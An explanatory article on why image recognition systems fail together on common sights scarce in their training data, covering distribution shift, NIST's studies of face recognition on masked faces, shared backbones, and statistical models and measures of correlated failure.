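# When recognition systems fail together on common sights they were not trained for

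## What does it mean for recognition systems to fail together on a common sight?

A recognition system is software that takes an image or a video and returns a label, a match, a location or a description. Phones use these systems to recognize their owners' faces, cars use them to find pedestrians, and hospitals use them to outline tumors on scans. The systems learn from collected images, and some everyday sights are scarce in those collections. A system may get such a sight wrong, and so may every other copy of it and the rival product that a customer would try next.

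### Training, testing and deployment

Developers begin with a collection of images, usually each paired with an answer, such as the word "bicycle" or the outline of a tumor. The software contains millions or billions of adjustable numbers. During training, it produces an answer for each image, and a procedure measures how far that answer is from the right one and adjusts the numbers slightly to reduce the error. After many rounds, the software answers most of the training images correctly. Because it could have memorized them, developers also count its errors on a held-out test set, a part of the collection they set aside before training. If the score satisfies them, they deploy the system by copying the software onto phones, cars or servers, where the images come from whatever is in front of the camera. The numbers normally stay fixed until the developer ships a new version.

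A test score is used to estimate a system's error rate on all the images it will receive in future, which nobody can measure directly. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), by Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, sets out the assumption behind this estimate, that test images and future images come from the same distribution, with each kind of image appearing about as often in both. The researchers then tested how a small violation of that assumption affects accuracy. They built a second test set for ImageNet, a standard collection of labeled photographs, using the same website, photographs from a similar period and the original labeling instructions. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points across a broad range of models, and the best model's accuracy fell from 83 to 72 percent. Recht and colleagues attributed the drop to slightly harder images. They had kept the change between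 test sets small by deliberately avoiding newer photographs, because cars and cell phones looked different by then than in the late 2000s.

A test set drawn from the same collection as the training data cannot reveal what that collection lacks. *Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction* (2024) attributes part of this problem to scale. If the world held 10^20 possible images, a sample of a billion would cover one in a hundred billion of them. Opinion polls can work with tiny samples because pollsters try to sample at random from the people they want to know about, but hardly anyone samples at random from the images a system will encounter.

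### Two frequencies

An unanticipated common pattern is a sight that is frequent where a system operates but rare or absent in the images its developers used to train and test it. It arises naturally, without anyone trying to deceive the system. The gap between the two frequencies can grow large without anyone noticing, as an invented example illustrates.

Suppose that a clear plastic rain cape appears in 1 of every 1,000,000 training images and in 1 of every 50 images in use. It is then 20,000 times as common in use. Suppose also that the system always fails on people in rain capes and fails on 1 percent of everything else. Its overall error rate is

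error = p × f + (1 − p) × g

where p is the share of images that show the cape, f the failure rate on those images and g the failure rate on the rest. With the training frequency, p is 0.000001 and the error comes to 1.0001 percent. With the frequency in use, p is 0.02 and the error comes to 2.98 percent. Errors have almost tripled, and two thirds of them have a single cause.

The developer would be unlikely to see even the drop of 0.0001 percentage points. A test set of 50,000 images, the usual size for ImageNet, would contain 0.05 rain capes on average, so the chance that it contains any is about 5 percent. If it did contain one and the system missed it, the score would fall by 0.002 percentage points.

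The ratio alone is not enough to identify such a sight. A sight in 1 of a billion training images and 1 of 50,000 images in use also has a ratio of 20,000, but few people would call it common. The absolute number of training examples matters too. If one training image in a million shows a rain cape, a collection of a million images has one example, while a collection of 2.3 billion has about 2,300, which might be enough to learn from. There is no natural cut-off, but the sight must be frequent enough in use to matter and too scarce in training for the system to have learned it.

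Most research on the subject uses the wider term out-of-distribution (OOD) input, which means an input unlike those in the training data. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021), a survey, distinguishes semantic shift, where the input is a new kind of thing, from covariate shift, where it is a known kind of thing that looks different. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) gives everyday examples of both. Its example of semantic shift is a bicycle shown to a system with no category for bicycles, and its example of covariate shift is familiar objects at night. An OOD detector is a rule that scores how unfamiliar an input is and flags it if the score exceeds a threshold.

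Unlike an out-of-distribution input, an unanticipated common pattern must occur often, and it may appear a few times in the training data. When it does appear there, mostly the proportions change between training and use. *WILDS* (2020), a collection of tests for systems outside the laboratory, uses the term subpopulation shift for a related case, in which the images in use come from one portion of the training distribution.

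### How a common sight stays out of the collection

Some sights become common after a system's training data has been collected, as face masks did in 2020. *Visual Classification via Description from Large Language Models* (2022) tested such a case with CLIP, an OpenAI model that learns to match pictures with captions. The researchers added five images of the Ever Given, the ship that blocked the Suez Canal in March 2021, and five of the online word game Wordle to ImageNet's 50,000 test images. Both had become popular only after CLIP was trained, so they said a search by name alone was bound to fail.

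In *TiC-CLIP*, Garg, Farajtabar and colleagues (2023) measured the same kind of aging on a larger scale. They compared OpenAI's CLIP models, trained on images up to 2020, with similar models trained on newer data. The older models lost about 8 percent in accuracy when matching pictures and captions from 2021 and 2022, and the gap was wider for captions that mentioned COVID-19. On standard benchmarks, however, the older models looked slightly more robust. When the models sorted pictures into ImageNet's categories, the average loss was only about 1 percent, but it was roughly 4 percent for motor vehicles. Such a change over time in the inputs a deployed system receives is called drift.

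Even without drift, the mismatch can exist from the first day of use if a sight is ordinary in places where few of the training photographs were taken. *WILDS* describes a medical system trained on patients from a few hospitals and then used in others, and an animal recognizer trained on images from one set of camera traps (cameras that take a picture when an animal passes) and then used on images from new ones. Household objects in poorer homes are a more everyday example.

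Other things are always present but seldom photographed or mentioned in captions, such as the guide cane that a blind person has at hand every day. In *Explaining CLIP's performance disparities on data from blind/low vision users*, Massiceti, Longden and colleagues (2023) searched the captions of three huge training collections for objects such as guide canes and Braille displays. These objects come up 16 to 17 times less often than everyday ones such as keys, and account for about 26 of every million noun phrases in the largest collection, which has 2.3 billion captions.

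Massiceti and colleagues saw the effect when they ran 25 versions of CLIP on video frames that blind and low-vision people had recorded. With the object alone in view and 20 possible answers, the models recognized disability-related objects 42 percent of the time and other objects 59 percent. In cluttered scenes, the figures were 26 and 51 percent. The captions are an imperfect guide to what the pictures show, since a cane may be visible but not mentioned. But a model that learns from pairs of pictures and captions learns little about canes from a picture whose caption doesn't mention one.

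### Copies, shared parts and separate builds

When one system fails on a common sight, whether others fail too depends a good deal on what they have in common. A fleet is a group of devices or vehicles that run the same software version. Unless the software is deliberately random, all of them give the same answer to the same image. In practice, their answers differ only because each camera records the scene from a different angle and in different light.

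Products from different makers may share a part, often a backbone. This is a pretrained image model that several products use as their first stage, with each maker adding its own last stage. CLIP is a popular choice. Massiceti and colleagues looked at two models that rely on it: OWL-ViT, which locates objects in a picture, and CLIPSeg, which outlines them. They found the weakness on blind users' images in both, based on examples rather than a full count.

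Recognition systems whose makers chose their own models and gathered their own images can still fail on the same images, if only because some images are hard for every system. Item difficulty is the probability that a system of a given kind fails on a particular image. A blurred photograph taken in the dark has a high item difficulty no matter who wrote the software.

Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Different Models, Shared Failures*, measured the effect of sharing in medical images. They took 17 public backbones, kept their weights fixed, and trained small final stages on top to outline polyps, a heart chamber, brain tumors and structures in the eye. They scored each outline by its overlap with a reference outline, then correlated the scores of each pair of systems, image by image. A correlation of 1 would mean that two systems' scores rise and fall in step, and 0 would mean no such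 relation.

Pairs of systems on the same backbone had average correlations between 0.96 and 0.99, depending on the task. Pairs on different backbones from one family, such as a larger and a smaller version of one design, averaged 0.40 to 0.75. Pairs from different families averaged 0.19 to 0.65. Systems that share a backbone are therefore almost copies of each other, while using backbones from different families lowers the correlation modestly compared with staying in one family. Even the systems from different families learned their task from the same medical images, so they were not fully independent. Systems from companies that use their own data might overlap less.

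Such sharing is usually called algorithmic monoculture. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) used the term for many decision-makers relying on the same algorithm. In *Picking on the Same Person*, Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022) extended it to systems that share components such as training data or a pretrained model. The wider sense is the useful one for recognition systems, where a shared backbone is easy to overlook. In either sense, monoculture refers only to the sharing, and whether the systems then fail together is a separate question. Bommasani and colleagues found that sharing training data reliably made the systems fail the same people, but sharing a pretrained model did so only with some methods of adapting it.

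### Why joint failure costs more

Suppose we add a second system to the rain cape example, and it also fails on every cape and on 1 percent of everything else. Each system then has an error rate of 2.98 percent. If their failures were independent, both would be wrong on about 0.09 percent of images, which is the product of their error rates. This figure is the independence baseline. The joint failure rate, the share of images on which every system in the group is actually wrong, is just over 2 percent, because both systems fail on every rain cape. This is correlated failure, in which two or more systems fail on the same inputs more often than they would if their failures were independent. A buyer who paid for the second system as a safeguard and assumed independence would expect it to catch about 97 percent of the first one's mistakes, but it catches only about a third.

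Something similar happens with real models. In *Hidden Clones*, Bugaud (2026) combined 17 models that answer questions about pictures into an ensemble, which chose each answer by weighted vote. On a benchmark of 20,001 questions, the ensemble was right 86.7 percent of the time, compared with 86.3 percent for the best single model. Bugaud estimates that the 17 models were statistically equivalent to fewer than three independent voters. All 17 were wrong on 1.1 percent of the questions. If their errors were independent, the expected rate would be far below one in a billion. Question difficulty must explain some of these shared failures, and benchmark questions are different from common sights in the street.

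Taking another photograph doesn't help when the cause of the failure, such as a rain cape the person is wearing, stays in the picture. If a system instead failed at random on 2 percent of attempts, three failures in a row would happen only about 8 times in a million, so most people could solve the problem by trying again. Switching products may not help either. Stanford HAI's *When AI Systems Systemically Fail* (2023) gives the example of a person who is in effect shut out of voice assistants because every one on the market uses the same algorithm, which can't understand the way they speak.

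Scattered errors are also spread out in time, so staff can deal with them one by one, whereas a shared cause produces many at once, perhaps on the first wet morning of autumn. Campbell reported in *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026) that several of Waymo's driverless taxis got stuck on flooded streets during one San Francisco storm in November 2026, though such an incident may result as much from a vehicle's decisions as from its recognition of water.

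In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) question whether monoculture is as harmful as this suggests. They warn against drawing conclusions from the comparison with farming, mentioned by Kleinberg and Raghavan, in which a single pathogen can ruin a whole crop. Their main case is hiring. They argue that when the number of jobs is fixed, the same number of applicants go without work whether or not firms share an algorithm, so using different algorithms only changes which applicants miss out. This argument does not carry over well to recognition, because recognizing one pedestrian does not stop a car from recognizing another. Hedden and Raghavan also grant that if firms hired everyone above a fixed score, with no limit on jobs, using different algorithms would leave fewer people out.

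Another of their points does apply here. When one algorithm produces all the outcomes, a fault in it is easier to find and remove than one that arises from the interaction of many algorithms. Twenty thousand failures on rain capes are worse when they happen than twenty thousand unrelated ones, but they are much easier to trace, and if the systems are copies of one program, a single correction can fix every copy.

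## What happened to face recognition when people put on masks?

In the spring of 2020, people in many countries began wearing face masks in public. Within weeks, face recognition systems all over the world were receiving images of covered faces, although they had been designed for bare ones and nobody in the industry had planned for the change. This is the clearest natural experiment on the subject because a new sight became common almost everywhere before the software had changed.

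Before the pandemic, people wore masks in hospitals, laboratories and polluted cities, but developers had little reason to collect pictures of them. Ngan, Grother and Hanaoka (2020), of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), note in *Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 6A* that photographs taken with a person's cooperation, such as those for identity cards, hardly ever showed a mask. Earlier research on covered faces mostly dealt with people trying to avoid recognition, for instance at crime scenes. NIST tests face recognition software from companies and universities around the world. It already had dozens of programs submitted before the pandemic, so it could measure how masks affected them.

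### How software matches two faces

The test concerned one-to-one matching, in which software decides whether two photographs show the same person. Phones that unlock by face do this, as do passport gates. The software finds the face in each photograph and converts it into a template, a set of numbers describing it. It then computes a similarity score from the two templates and reports a match if the score reaches a threshold, T.

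It can go wrong by rejecting a genuine pair (two photographs of one person) or by accepting an impostor pair (photographs of two different people). The two error rates are

false non-match rate = genuine pairs scoring below T ÷ all genuine pairs

false match rate = impostor pairs scoring T or higher ÷ all impostor pairs

A higher threshold keeps out more impostors but also rejects more genuine users. If a mask makes two photographs of the same person look less alike, their similarity score falls, and if it falls below the threshold T, the result is a false non-match.

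Each algorithm NIST tests scores similarity on its own scale, so Ngan and colleagues set a separate threshold for each one, at which it wrongly accepted 1 in 100,000 pairs of unmasked photographs of different people. They kept the same thresholds when they added masks, because most operators leave theirs fixed.

### Digital masks on border photographs

NIST's study, published in July 2020, covered 89 algorithms submitted between April 2019 and March 2020. It used 6.2 million photographs of about a million people from US government files. About 1 million of the photographs were portraits of applicants for immigration benefits, taken in an office against a white background. The other 5.2 million were webcam pictures of travelers entering the country, taken quickly and sometimes at an angle or in poor light.

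Software located the facial features in each border picture and drew a mask in one solid color over the lower face. NIST used nine versions of the mask, which differed in shape, color and how much of the nose they covered. It left the application portraits unmasked, so each comparison was like checking a masked traveler against an old passport photo. Ngan, Grother and Hanaoka (2020) report 3.2 million genuine comparisons and 200 million impostor comparisons in *Evaluation of Face Recognition Accuracy for Subjects Potentially Wearing Face Masks*.

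The researchers drew masks onto photographs instead of photographing people in real ones. This let them run an algorithm on the same picture with and without a mask, so a difference in the result could not come from a change in the travelers or the lighting.

### How much worse the algorithms became

All the algorithms rejected more genuine pairs when the traveler wore a mask, except three that already rejected every genuine pair without one. Without masks, the most accurate algorithms rejected about 0.3 percent of genuine pairs. With the mask that covered the most, around 70 percent of the face, the best rate was about 5 percent. On 3.2 million genuine pairs, that is a rise from roughly 10,000 rejections to 160,000. Some algorithms that were competitive on bare faces, with error rates below 1 percent, rejected between 20 and 50 percent of genuine pairs with masks.

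The table gives the false non-match rates of five algorithms under a light-blue mask as wide as the face.

| Developer | No mask | Nose uncovered | Typical coverage | Nearly up to the eyes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepGlint | 0.39% | 0.77% | 2.37% | 4.55% |
| Paravision | 0.88% | 1.24% | 2.81% | 4.76% |
| NTechLab | 0.33% | 1.79% | 6.42% | 11.26% |
| Innovatrics | 0.59% | 5.43% | 22.10% | 31.18% |
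| Neurotechnology | 1.00% | 7.94% | 34.50% | 44.60% |

Accuracy on bare faces was a poor guide to accuracy on masked ones. Without masks, NTechLab had the lowest error rate of the 89 algorithms, and Paravision ranked 31st. With masks, Paravision ranked second, behind DeepGlint. Among algorithms that rejected fewer than 1 percent of genuine pairs without masks, the rejection rate with a mask of typical coverage ranged from 2.4 percent to 50 percent. Masks made all the algorithms less accurate, but by very different amounts. The study does not explain why. Some developers may have had more covered faces in their training data, or their software may have relied more on the area around the eyes.

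The median algorithm's error rate was about 10 times the unmasked rate when the mask left the nose uncovered, 25 times with typical coverage and 36 times when the mask reached nearly to the eyes. Wide masks caused about twice as many false non-matches as round ones. Most algorithms also did worse with black masks than with light-blue ones, for reasons the researchers could not identify.

False matches fell slightly, usually by less than half. Masks therefore kept out people who should have been let in, but did not make it easier for strangers to get in, at least when the stored photograph showed a bare face.

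Ngan and colleagues warned that a second attempt, which usually helps after a bad angle or poor light, may not help with masks if the algorithm systematically fails on them.

### Different faults behind the same rejection

The software could fail to match a masked traveler at two stages. It might not produce a template, often because it did not find a face, or it might produce one that scored too low against the stored photograph. NIST counted both as false non-matches, but also measured failures to produce a template separately on 10,000 images of each mask type.

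Two algorithms failed in different ways. With the wide light-blue mask at typical coverage, Idemia's algorithm failed to produce a template for only 0.7 percent of images but rejected 65 percent of genuine pairs. Most of its errors seem to have come after the template was made, although software can produce a template without locating the face correctly. Rank One's algorithm produced no template for 36 percent of images and rejected 55 percent of genuine pairs. At the highest coverage, changing the mask from light blue to black raised its template failures from 29 to 77 percent and its rejections from 62 to 96 percent.

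The template failures also suggest that some algorithms may share parts. SenseTime and the Chinese University of Hong Kong submitted separate algorithms, but their failure rates were identical to three decimal places for all 18 mask types in this part of the test. The same was true of three other pairs of developers: Tech5 and BioID, Shanghai Jiao Tong University and Shanghai University, and AlphaSSTG and DiDi. Each pair most likely used the same face detector, the component that finds faces, though NIST does not say so. If so, the two algorithms in each pair would have missed the same faces at that stage. Their overall error rates still differed. Under a typical light-blue mask, for example, Tech5's algorithm rejected 8.4 percent of genuine photo pairs and BioID's rejected 11.6 percent.

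### Did the algorithms reject the same people?

The study shows that error rates rose together, but not whether the algorithms failed on the same travelers. Finding out would require comparing the algorithms' decisions pair by pair, and the researchers published only each algorithm's total.

These totals don't show how often two algorithms rejected the same pairs. With the mask that reached nearly to the eyes, Innovatrics' algorithm rejected 31 percent of genuine pairs and Neurotechnology's rejected 45 percent. The share that both rejected could be anywhere from zero to 31 percent, and would be about 14 percent if their failures were independent. An airport that kept one algorithm as a backup for the other would need to know the actual share.

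There is reason to expect the algorithms to fail on many of the same pictures. They all received the same border pictures, and one taken at a bad angle or in poor light is probably hard for most of them, with or without a mask. But their different faults could reduce the overlap, since one algorithm may fail to find a face in a picture where another has trouble only when it compares templates.

The totals do, however, imply some correlation once masked and unmasked travelers are counted together. Suppose that half of all travelers wear the mask with the highest coverage, and that DeepGlint's and NTechLab's algorithms fail independently within each half. Their overall error rates would be 2.5 and 5.8 percent, so the independence baseline would be 0.14 percent. But both would fail on the same 0.26 percent of travelers, nearly twice the baseline, because both do worse on the masked half. If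 the same masked faces were also harder for both algorithms, the figure would be even higher.

### What simulated masks leave out

NIST's simulated masks fitted each face, whereas real masks come in standard sizes and may slip or gape. The simulated masks had no patterns, logos or texture, and they did not affect the camera's exposure. A real black mask can cause the camera to overexpose the skin around the eyes, and a white one can cause it to underexpose that skin. The researchers listed these limits and noted that they had not tested masks combined with glasses or protective eyewear.

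Tests with physical cameras suggest that some failures happen before the matching software receives an image. Biometric Update's *Facial recognition up to 96 percent accurate with masks* describes one system in the 2020 Biometric Technology Rally whose camera failed to capture an image in 6 percent of attempts with bare faces and 14 percent with masked ones. NIST's tests could not detect such failures because they used existing photographs. NIST's figures also did not measure products used in airports or phones. According to its *Face Recognition Software Shows Improvement in Recognizing Masked Faces*, developers do not say whether the algorithms they submit are in commercial use.

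### How quickly accuracy recovered

Some developers improved their software within months. Slides that Ngan and colleagues presented in October 2020 show that one developer's error rate with a typical mask fell from 43 percent before the pandemic to 5 percent in July. In November, *Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 6B* (Ngan, Grother and Hanaoka, 2020) covered 65 algorithms submitted since the middle of March, and all of them still rejected more people with masks than without.

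Newer algorithms had a median error rate on masked faces about 25 percent lower than that of algorithms from before the pandemic. Biometric Update's *Face biometrics accuracy identifying mask wearers improves in latest NIST FRVT report* linked the improvement to companies training on new datasets of partly covered faces. That is probably right for the developers whose error rates fell most, some by a factor of ten. But NIST did not know which algorithms were meant to handle masks, and its two medians came from different groups of submissions, so the 25 percent drop does not measure the effect of retraining alone.

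The gains were uneven. The best algorithms now rejected between 2.4 and 5 percent of masked travelers, about as many as the best had rejected without masks in mid-2017. Others that did well on bare faces still rejected 10 to 40 percent. According to Biometric Update, DeepGlint's and Paravision's pre-pandemic algorithms remained the most accurate, so the best results did not depend on retraining after masks became common.

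Besides training on masked faces, developers could change what the software compares. Ngan and colleagues outlined a system that first checks for a mask. It always extracts a template of the area around the eyes, and adds one of the whole face if there is no mask. It then compares whole faces if neither face is masked, and eye areas otherwise. This requires more computation, and Biometric Update's *NIST face biometrics accuracy update shows same top vendors* reports that NIST raised its time limit for extracting features from 1.0 to 1.5 seconds.

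The November study also tested what happens when both photographs show a mask, as they might if an airport photographed passengers at check-in and matched them again at the gate. Many algorithms rejected fewer genuine pairs, but most accepted impostors 10 to 100 times more often at the same threshold, presumably because two strangers look more alike when the same mask covers most of each face. These false matches may go unnoticed, whereas a passenger who is wrongly rejected will notice. Only the algorithms from Idemia and Pensees kept their false match rates roughly constant.

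NIST continued to test algorithms on masked faces, but when it updated its programme page, *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT)*, in March 2025, the page still listed the November 2020 study as the latest report on masks. The most recent masked results appear to be in Neurotechnology's *FRTE Face Masks Effects*, which summarizes NIST's table as of December 2023. The best algorithm then rejected 0.60 percent of masked travelers, while the lowest rate without masks was 0.13 percent. Neurotechnology's own algorithm rejected 0.75 percent, down from 34.5 percent under a typical mask in the first study. The company gives a false match rate of 0.0001 percent for these results, ten times stricter than in 2020, so the algorithms may have improved more than the drop in rejections indicates.

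By September 2026, the best algorithms rejected 0.14 percent of unmasked travelers when matching visa photographs with border pictures, according to Biometric Update's *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities*. There seems to be no comparable published result for masked faces from 2025 or 2026, so it is unclear whether the remaining gap between masked and unmasked faces has closed.

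## How can one tell that failures are correlated?

Measuring how often two systems fail together requires a record of which systems were wrong on each image. Separate error totals, like NIST's for masked travelers, only limit how large or small the overlap can be. If two systems have error rates p₁ and p₂, the share of images both get wrong is at most the smaller rate and at least p₁ + p₂ − 1, or zero if that is negative. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use the same kind of limit in *What Paired Evaluations Reveal Under Visual Perturbations*, which pairs one model's answers on clean images with its answers on altered copies.

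Joint failures are easy to count once the records exist. It is harder to judge whether there are more than chance would produce, because two poor systems will often be wrong together even if their failures are unrelated. The usual comparison is with the independence baseline, the joint failure rate expected if the systems failed independently. A rate well above this baseline means that something connects the failures, though not necessarily a shared part or a shared mistake.

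### Why separately made systems fail together

Some engineers working on software for aircraft and nuclear reactors had several teams write the same program separately, then ran the versions side by side so that a majority could outvote a faulty one. They often assumed that programs written independently would fail independently. *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985) showed that this does not follow. The argument applies equally to recognition systems and images.

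One development process could produce many different systems, for instance by training the same design on the same photographs from different random starting values. Item difficulty, d(x), is the share of all these possible systems that fail on image x. If we pick two of them independently at random, the chance that both fail on image x is d(x)².

In use, the image is also a matter of chance. Writing E for the average over all images, weighted by how often each one appears, we get

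P(one system fails) = E[d(x)]

P(both fail) = E[d(x)²] = (E[d(x)])² + Var(d(x))

The last step follows from the definition of variance, which is the average of the squares minus the square of the average. The term (E[d(x)])² is the independence baseline, and Var(d(x)) is the amount by which the true rate exceeds it. The variance is zero only if every image is equally difficult, which Eckhardt and Lee thought unlikely in most applications. Otherwise it is positive, and two systems from one process will, on average, fail together more often than the baseline.

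Two coins can be correlated even if neither influences the other. Suppose each lands tails with probability 0.4 under one condition and 0.6 under another, and the two conditions are equally likely. Each coin lands tails half the time, so the baseline for two tails is 0.25. The true probability is 0.5 × 0.4² + 0.5 × 0.6², or 0.26. If one coin lands tails, the condition is more likely to be the one that favors tails, so the other coin is more likely to land tails too. Similarly, when one system fails on an image, the image is probably a hard one, so another system is more likely to fail on it too.

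Correlation between failures depends on how much difficulty varies across inputs, not on how high it is. Systems that each fail on every image with probability 0.2 can be independent despite being unreliable, while very reliable systems can be far from independent if their few failures fall on the same few inputs. Eckhardt and Lee calculated an example in which programs fail on 2 of every 10,000 inputs on average, almost 99 percent of inputs cause no failures, and 10 percent of programs fail on the hardest inputs. Bringing the failure rate of a majority vote below one in a billion would take 17 versions, but an engineer who assumed independence would expect 5 to be enough. Eckhardt and Lee invented these difficulties because they lacked data, so the example shows only how large the mistake could be.

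If more than half of all possible systems fail on an input, adding systems to a vote makes the majority more likely to be wrong about it. For example, if each camera in a group misses rain capes 60 percent of the time, a majority vote would miss them more often than a single camera would.

### A worked example

Suppose that 30 percent of the images in use show a new pattern. Each system errs on 20 percent of these images and on 1 percent of the rest. Within each group, the systems fail independently. Each system's overall error rate is

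0.30 × 0.20 + 0.70 × 0.01 = 0.067

and the share of images on which two systems are both wrong is

0.30 × 0.20² + 0.70 × 0.01² = 0.0121

If the two systems failed independently, the baseline joint failure rate would be 0.067², or 0.45 percent. The true rate is 1.21 percent, about 2.7 times as high, and the difference of 0.76 percentage points is the variance of item difficulty. With three systems, the joint failure rate is 0.24 percent against a baseline of 0.03 percent, or eight times as high. This ratio grows with every system added, so the baseline is most misleading for buyers with the most backup systems.

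More than 99 percent of the two systems' joint failures involve the new pattern. When one system fails, the other also fails 18 percent of the time, compared with the 6.7 percent expected if their failures were independent. The second system is still worth having because it is right in the other 82 percent of cases where the first is wrong.

In the example, the two systems' failures are correlated as long as both fail more often on the same group of images than on the rest. This can happen even if the systems share no code, backbone or training images.

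### Systems from different processes

Companies that choose their own designs and collect their own images do not follow a single development process, and an image that is hard for one company's systems may be easy for another's. Littlewood and Miller (1989) extended the model to this case in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*. If dA(x) is the difficulty of image x for systems from process A, and dB(x) its difficulty for systems from process B, then

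P(both fail) = E[dA(x) × dB(x)] = E[dA(x)] × E[dB(x)] + Cov(dA(x), dB(x))

A covariance replaces the variance. It is positive if images that are hard for A tend to be hard for B, and negative if they tend to be easy for B. Because a covariance, unlike a variance, can be negative, two systems from different processes can in theory fail together less often than independent ones would.

For example, suppose half of the images are taken by day and half at night. Process A makes systems that fail on 1 percent of the day images and 9 percent of the night images, while process B makes systems with the opposite rates. Each system fails on 5 percent of all images, so the baseline is 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25 percent. But a system from A and a system from B both fail on only 0.01 × 0.09, or 0.09 percent, of the images, by day and at night.

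Littlewood and Miller also showed that using different processes lowers the chance of joint failure. For two systems, the square of dA(x) − dB(x) is never negative, so the average of dA(x) × dB(x) cannot exceed the midpoint between the average of dA(x)² and the average of dB(x)². A mixed pair is therefore at least as good as the average of a pair from A and a pair from B. It may still be worse than two systems from the better process, so being different is not enough reason for a buyer to accept a weak second system.

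How far the covariance falls in practice depends on what the makers' image collections have in common. Blurred and dark pictures raise it because they are hard for every system. A sight missing from both collections also raises it, even if the two companies have never shared code. Littlewood and Miller's result does not guarantee that different training data will make the covariance negative, or even small.

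Repairs can also change the correlation between failures. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* extends these models to programs that developers keep debugging. Debugging makes each program more reliable, but it may also make the programs less diverse. Something similar could happen in recognition if two companies add photographs of the same well-known failures to their training data. Each system would make fewer errors, but a larger share of the remaining errors might be on sights that neither company had thought of.

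### A test with 27 programs

These formulas don't show how large the effect is in real software. Knight and Leveson (1986) measured it in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. They asked 27 students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine to each write a program from the same specification without discussing it. Each program had to read simulated radar reflections and decide whether to launch an interceptor against a missile.

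Knight and Leveson required each finished program to pass a different set of 200 random tests, because a single set would have caught the same faults in all of them and made the programs that passed look more independent than they were. They then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs. A program failed on an input if it crashed or if any of its 241 results differed from those of a reference program that had gone through several million tests.

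Individually, the programs were very good. Six never failed, and even the worst failed on less than 1 percent of inputs. Knight and Leveson then calculated how often more than one program should fail on the same input if the failures were independent:

P(more than one fails) = 1 − P₀ − P₁

Here P₀ is the probability that no program fails, the product of all 27 success rates, and P₁ is the probability that exactly one does. With the published failure rates, the formula gives about 127 inputs in a million. The actual number was 1,255, about ten times as many. On two inputs, eight programs failed at once. The test statistic was 100.51, and any value above 2.33 would have been enough to reject independence with 99 percent confidence.

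About half of the 45 faults found involved more than one program. For example, a program can check whether three points lie on a straight line by measuring the angle between them, which is either 0 or 180 degrees if they do. More than one student forgot about 180 degrees. One of the resulting programs failed 231 times. Another failed 37 times, always on inputs where the first also failed. The students had no contact with one another, and shared faults appeared across both universities. In a questionnaire, the students named surprisingly similar parts of the task as the hardest, which fits Eckhardt and Lee's explanation.

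But programs that share a mistake do not always fail together. Four students wrote programs that compared the cosines of angles when they should have compared the angles themselves, and rounding sometimes made the answer wrong. This fault caused between 71 and 206 failures in each program, but there were only eight inputs on which it made more than one program fail. So knowing that two systems share a flaw is not enough to estimate how often they will fail together.

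When three of Knight and Leveson's programs voted, the group was on average about ten times as reliable as a single program, although some groups were considerably less reliable than some single programs. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) point this out in *Modelling software design diversity*, where they object to the frequent use of the experiment as a reason not to write separate versions at all. Joint failures can be ten times as common as the baseline and still be rare enough to make a backup worthwhile.

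The experiment covered one task and programs of at most about a thousand lines, and Knight and Leveson did not claim that the result would hold for other tasks or programs. The tenfold excess does not apply to camera recognition systems, whose errors come mostly from training images rather than from a programmer's mistakes in geometry. The method can still be used on them, because it needs only a record of which systems failed on which inputs.

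### Error consistency

Researchers who compare vision models often use a measure called error consistency, or kappa. It takes into account only whether each answer is right. Two systems agree on an image if both are right or both are wrong, and

kappa = (observed agreement − expected agreement) ÷ (1 − expected agreement)

The expected agreement is what independent systems with the same error rates would reach, p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂). Kappa is 1 if the two systems fail on exactly the same images, 0 if their failures overlap only as much as chance would produce, and negative if they overlap less than chance would produce.

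In the worked example, the systems are both right on 87.8 percent of images and both wrong on 1.2 percent, so they agree on 89.0 percent. Independent systems would agree on 87.5 percent. This gives a kappa of about 0.12, which looks reassuringly low. Kappa rescales the excess in Eckhardt and Lee's formula. For two systems with the same error rate p, it equals the rate of joint failures above that expected under independence, divided by p × (1 − p).

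The division makes kappa hard to interpret as a measure of risk. The table shows how the two systems' results change as the new pattern becomes more common, while their error rates on each kind of image stay the same.

| Images with the new pattern | Each system wrong | Both wrong | Baseline | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00% | 0.01% | 0.01% | 0 |
| 5% | 1.95% | 0.21% | 0.04% | 0.09 |
| 30% | 6.70% | 1.21% | 0.45% | 0.12 |
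| 60% | 12.40% | 2.40% | 1.54% | 0.08 |
| 100% | 20.00% | 4.00% | 4.00% | 0 |

As the share of images showing the pattern rises from 30 to 60 percent, joint failures double while kappa falls by a third. When every image shows the pattern, kappa returns to zero because all the images are equally hard again. Yet both systems now fail on 4 percent of images, 400 times as often as before the pattern appeared. A researcher who tested the two systems only on the new pattern would correctly find that their errors were independent, and might recommend one as a backup for the other, but that independence would be a poor guide to their safety.

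In *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026) compare the errors of models and people. They warn that agreement on clear pictures can look high simply because errors are so rare. They therefore grouped distorted pictures by how much harder people found them than clear ones, and used the agreement between two people as a reference point for the agreement between a person and a model.

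Xu and colleagues also counted how often two observers who were both wrong gave the same wrong answer, which kappa ignores. This matters when one system is used to check another. If both take a person in a rain cape for a tent, their answers match and nobody notices the mistake, whereas if one reports a tent and the other a bird, the disagreement can at least alert an operator. The joint failure rate counts both cases alike, so matching errors are worth recording separately.

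### Trivial and impossible images

On ordinary test images, the kappa between vision models tends to be high, even if their designs differ. In *Trivial or Impossible*, Meding, Schulze Buschoff and colleagues (2022) investigated why. They trained variants of one network, ResNet-18, on ImageNet, usually changing one thing at a time, such as the learning rate, the order of the images, the random starting values or the architecture. Kappa was around 0.7 whatever they changed, and changing the architecture affected it hardly more than slight randomness in the hardware did.

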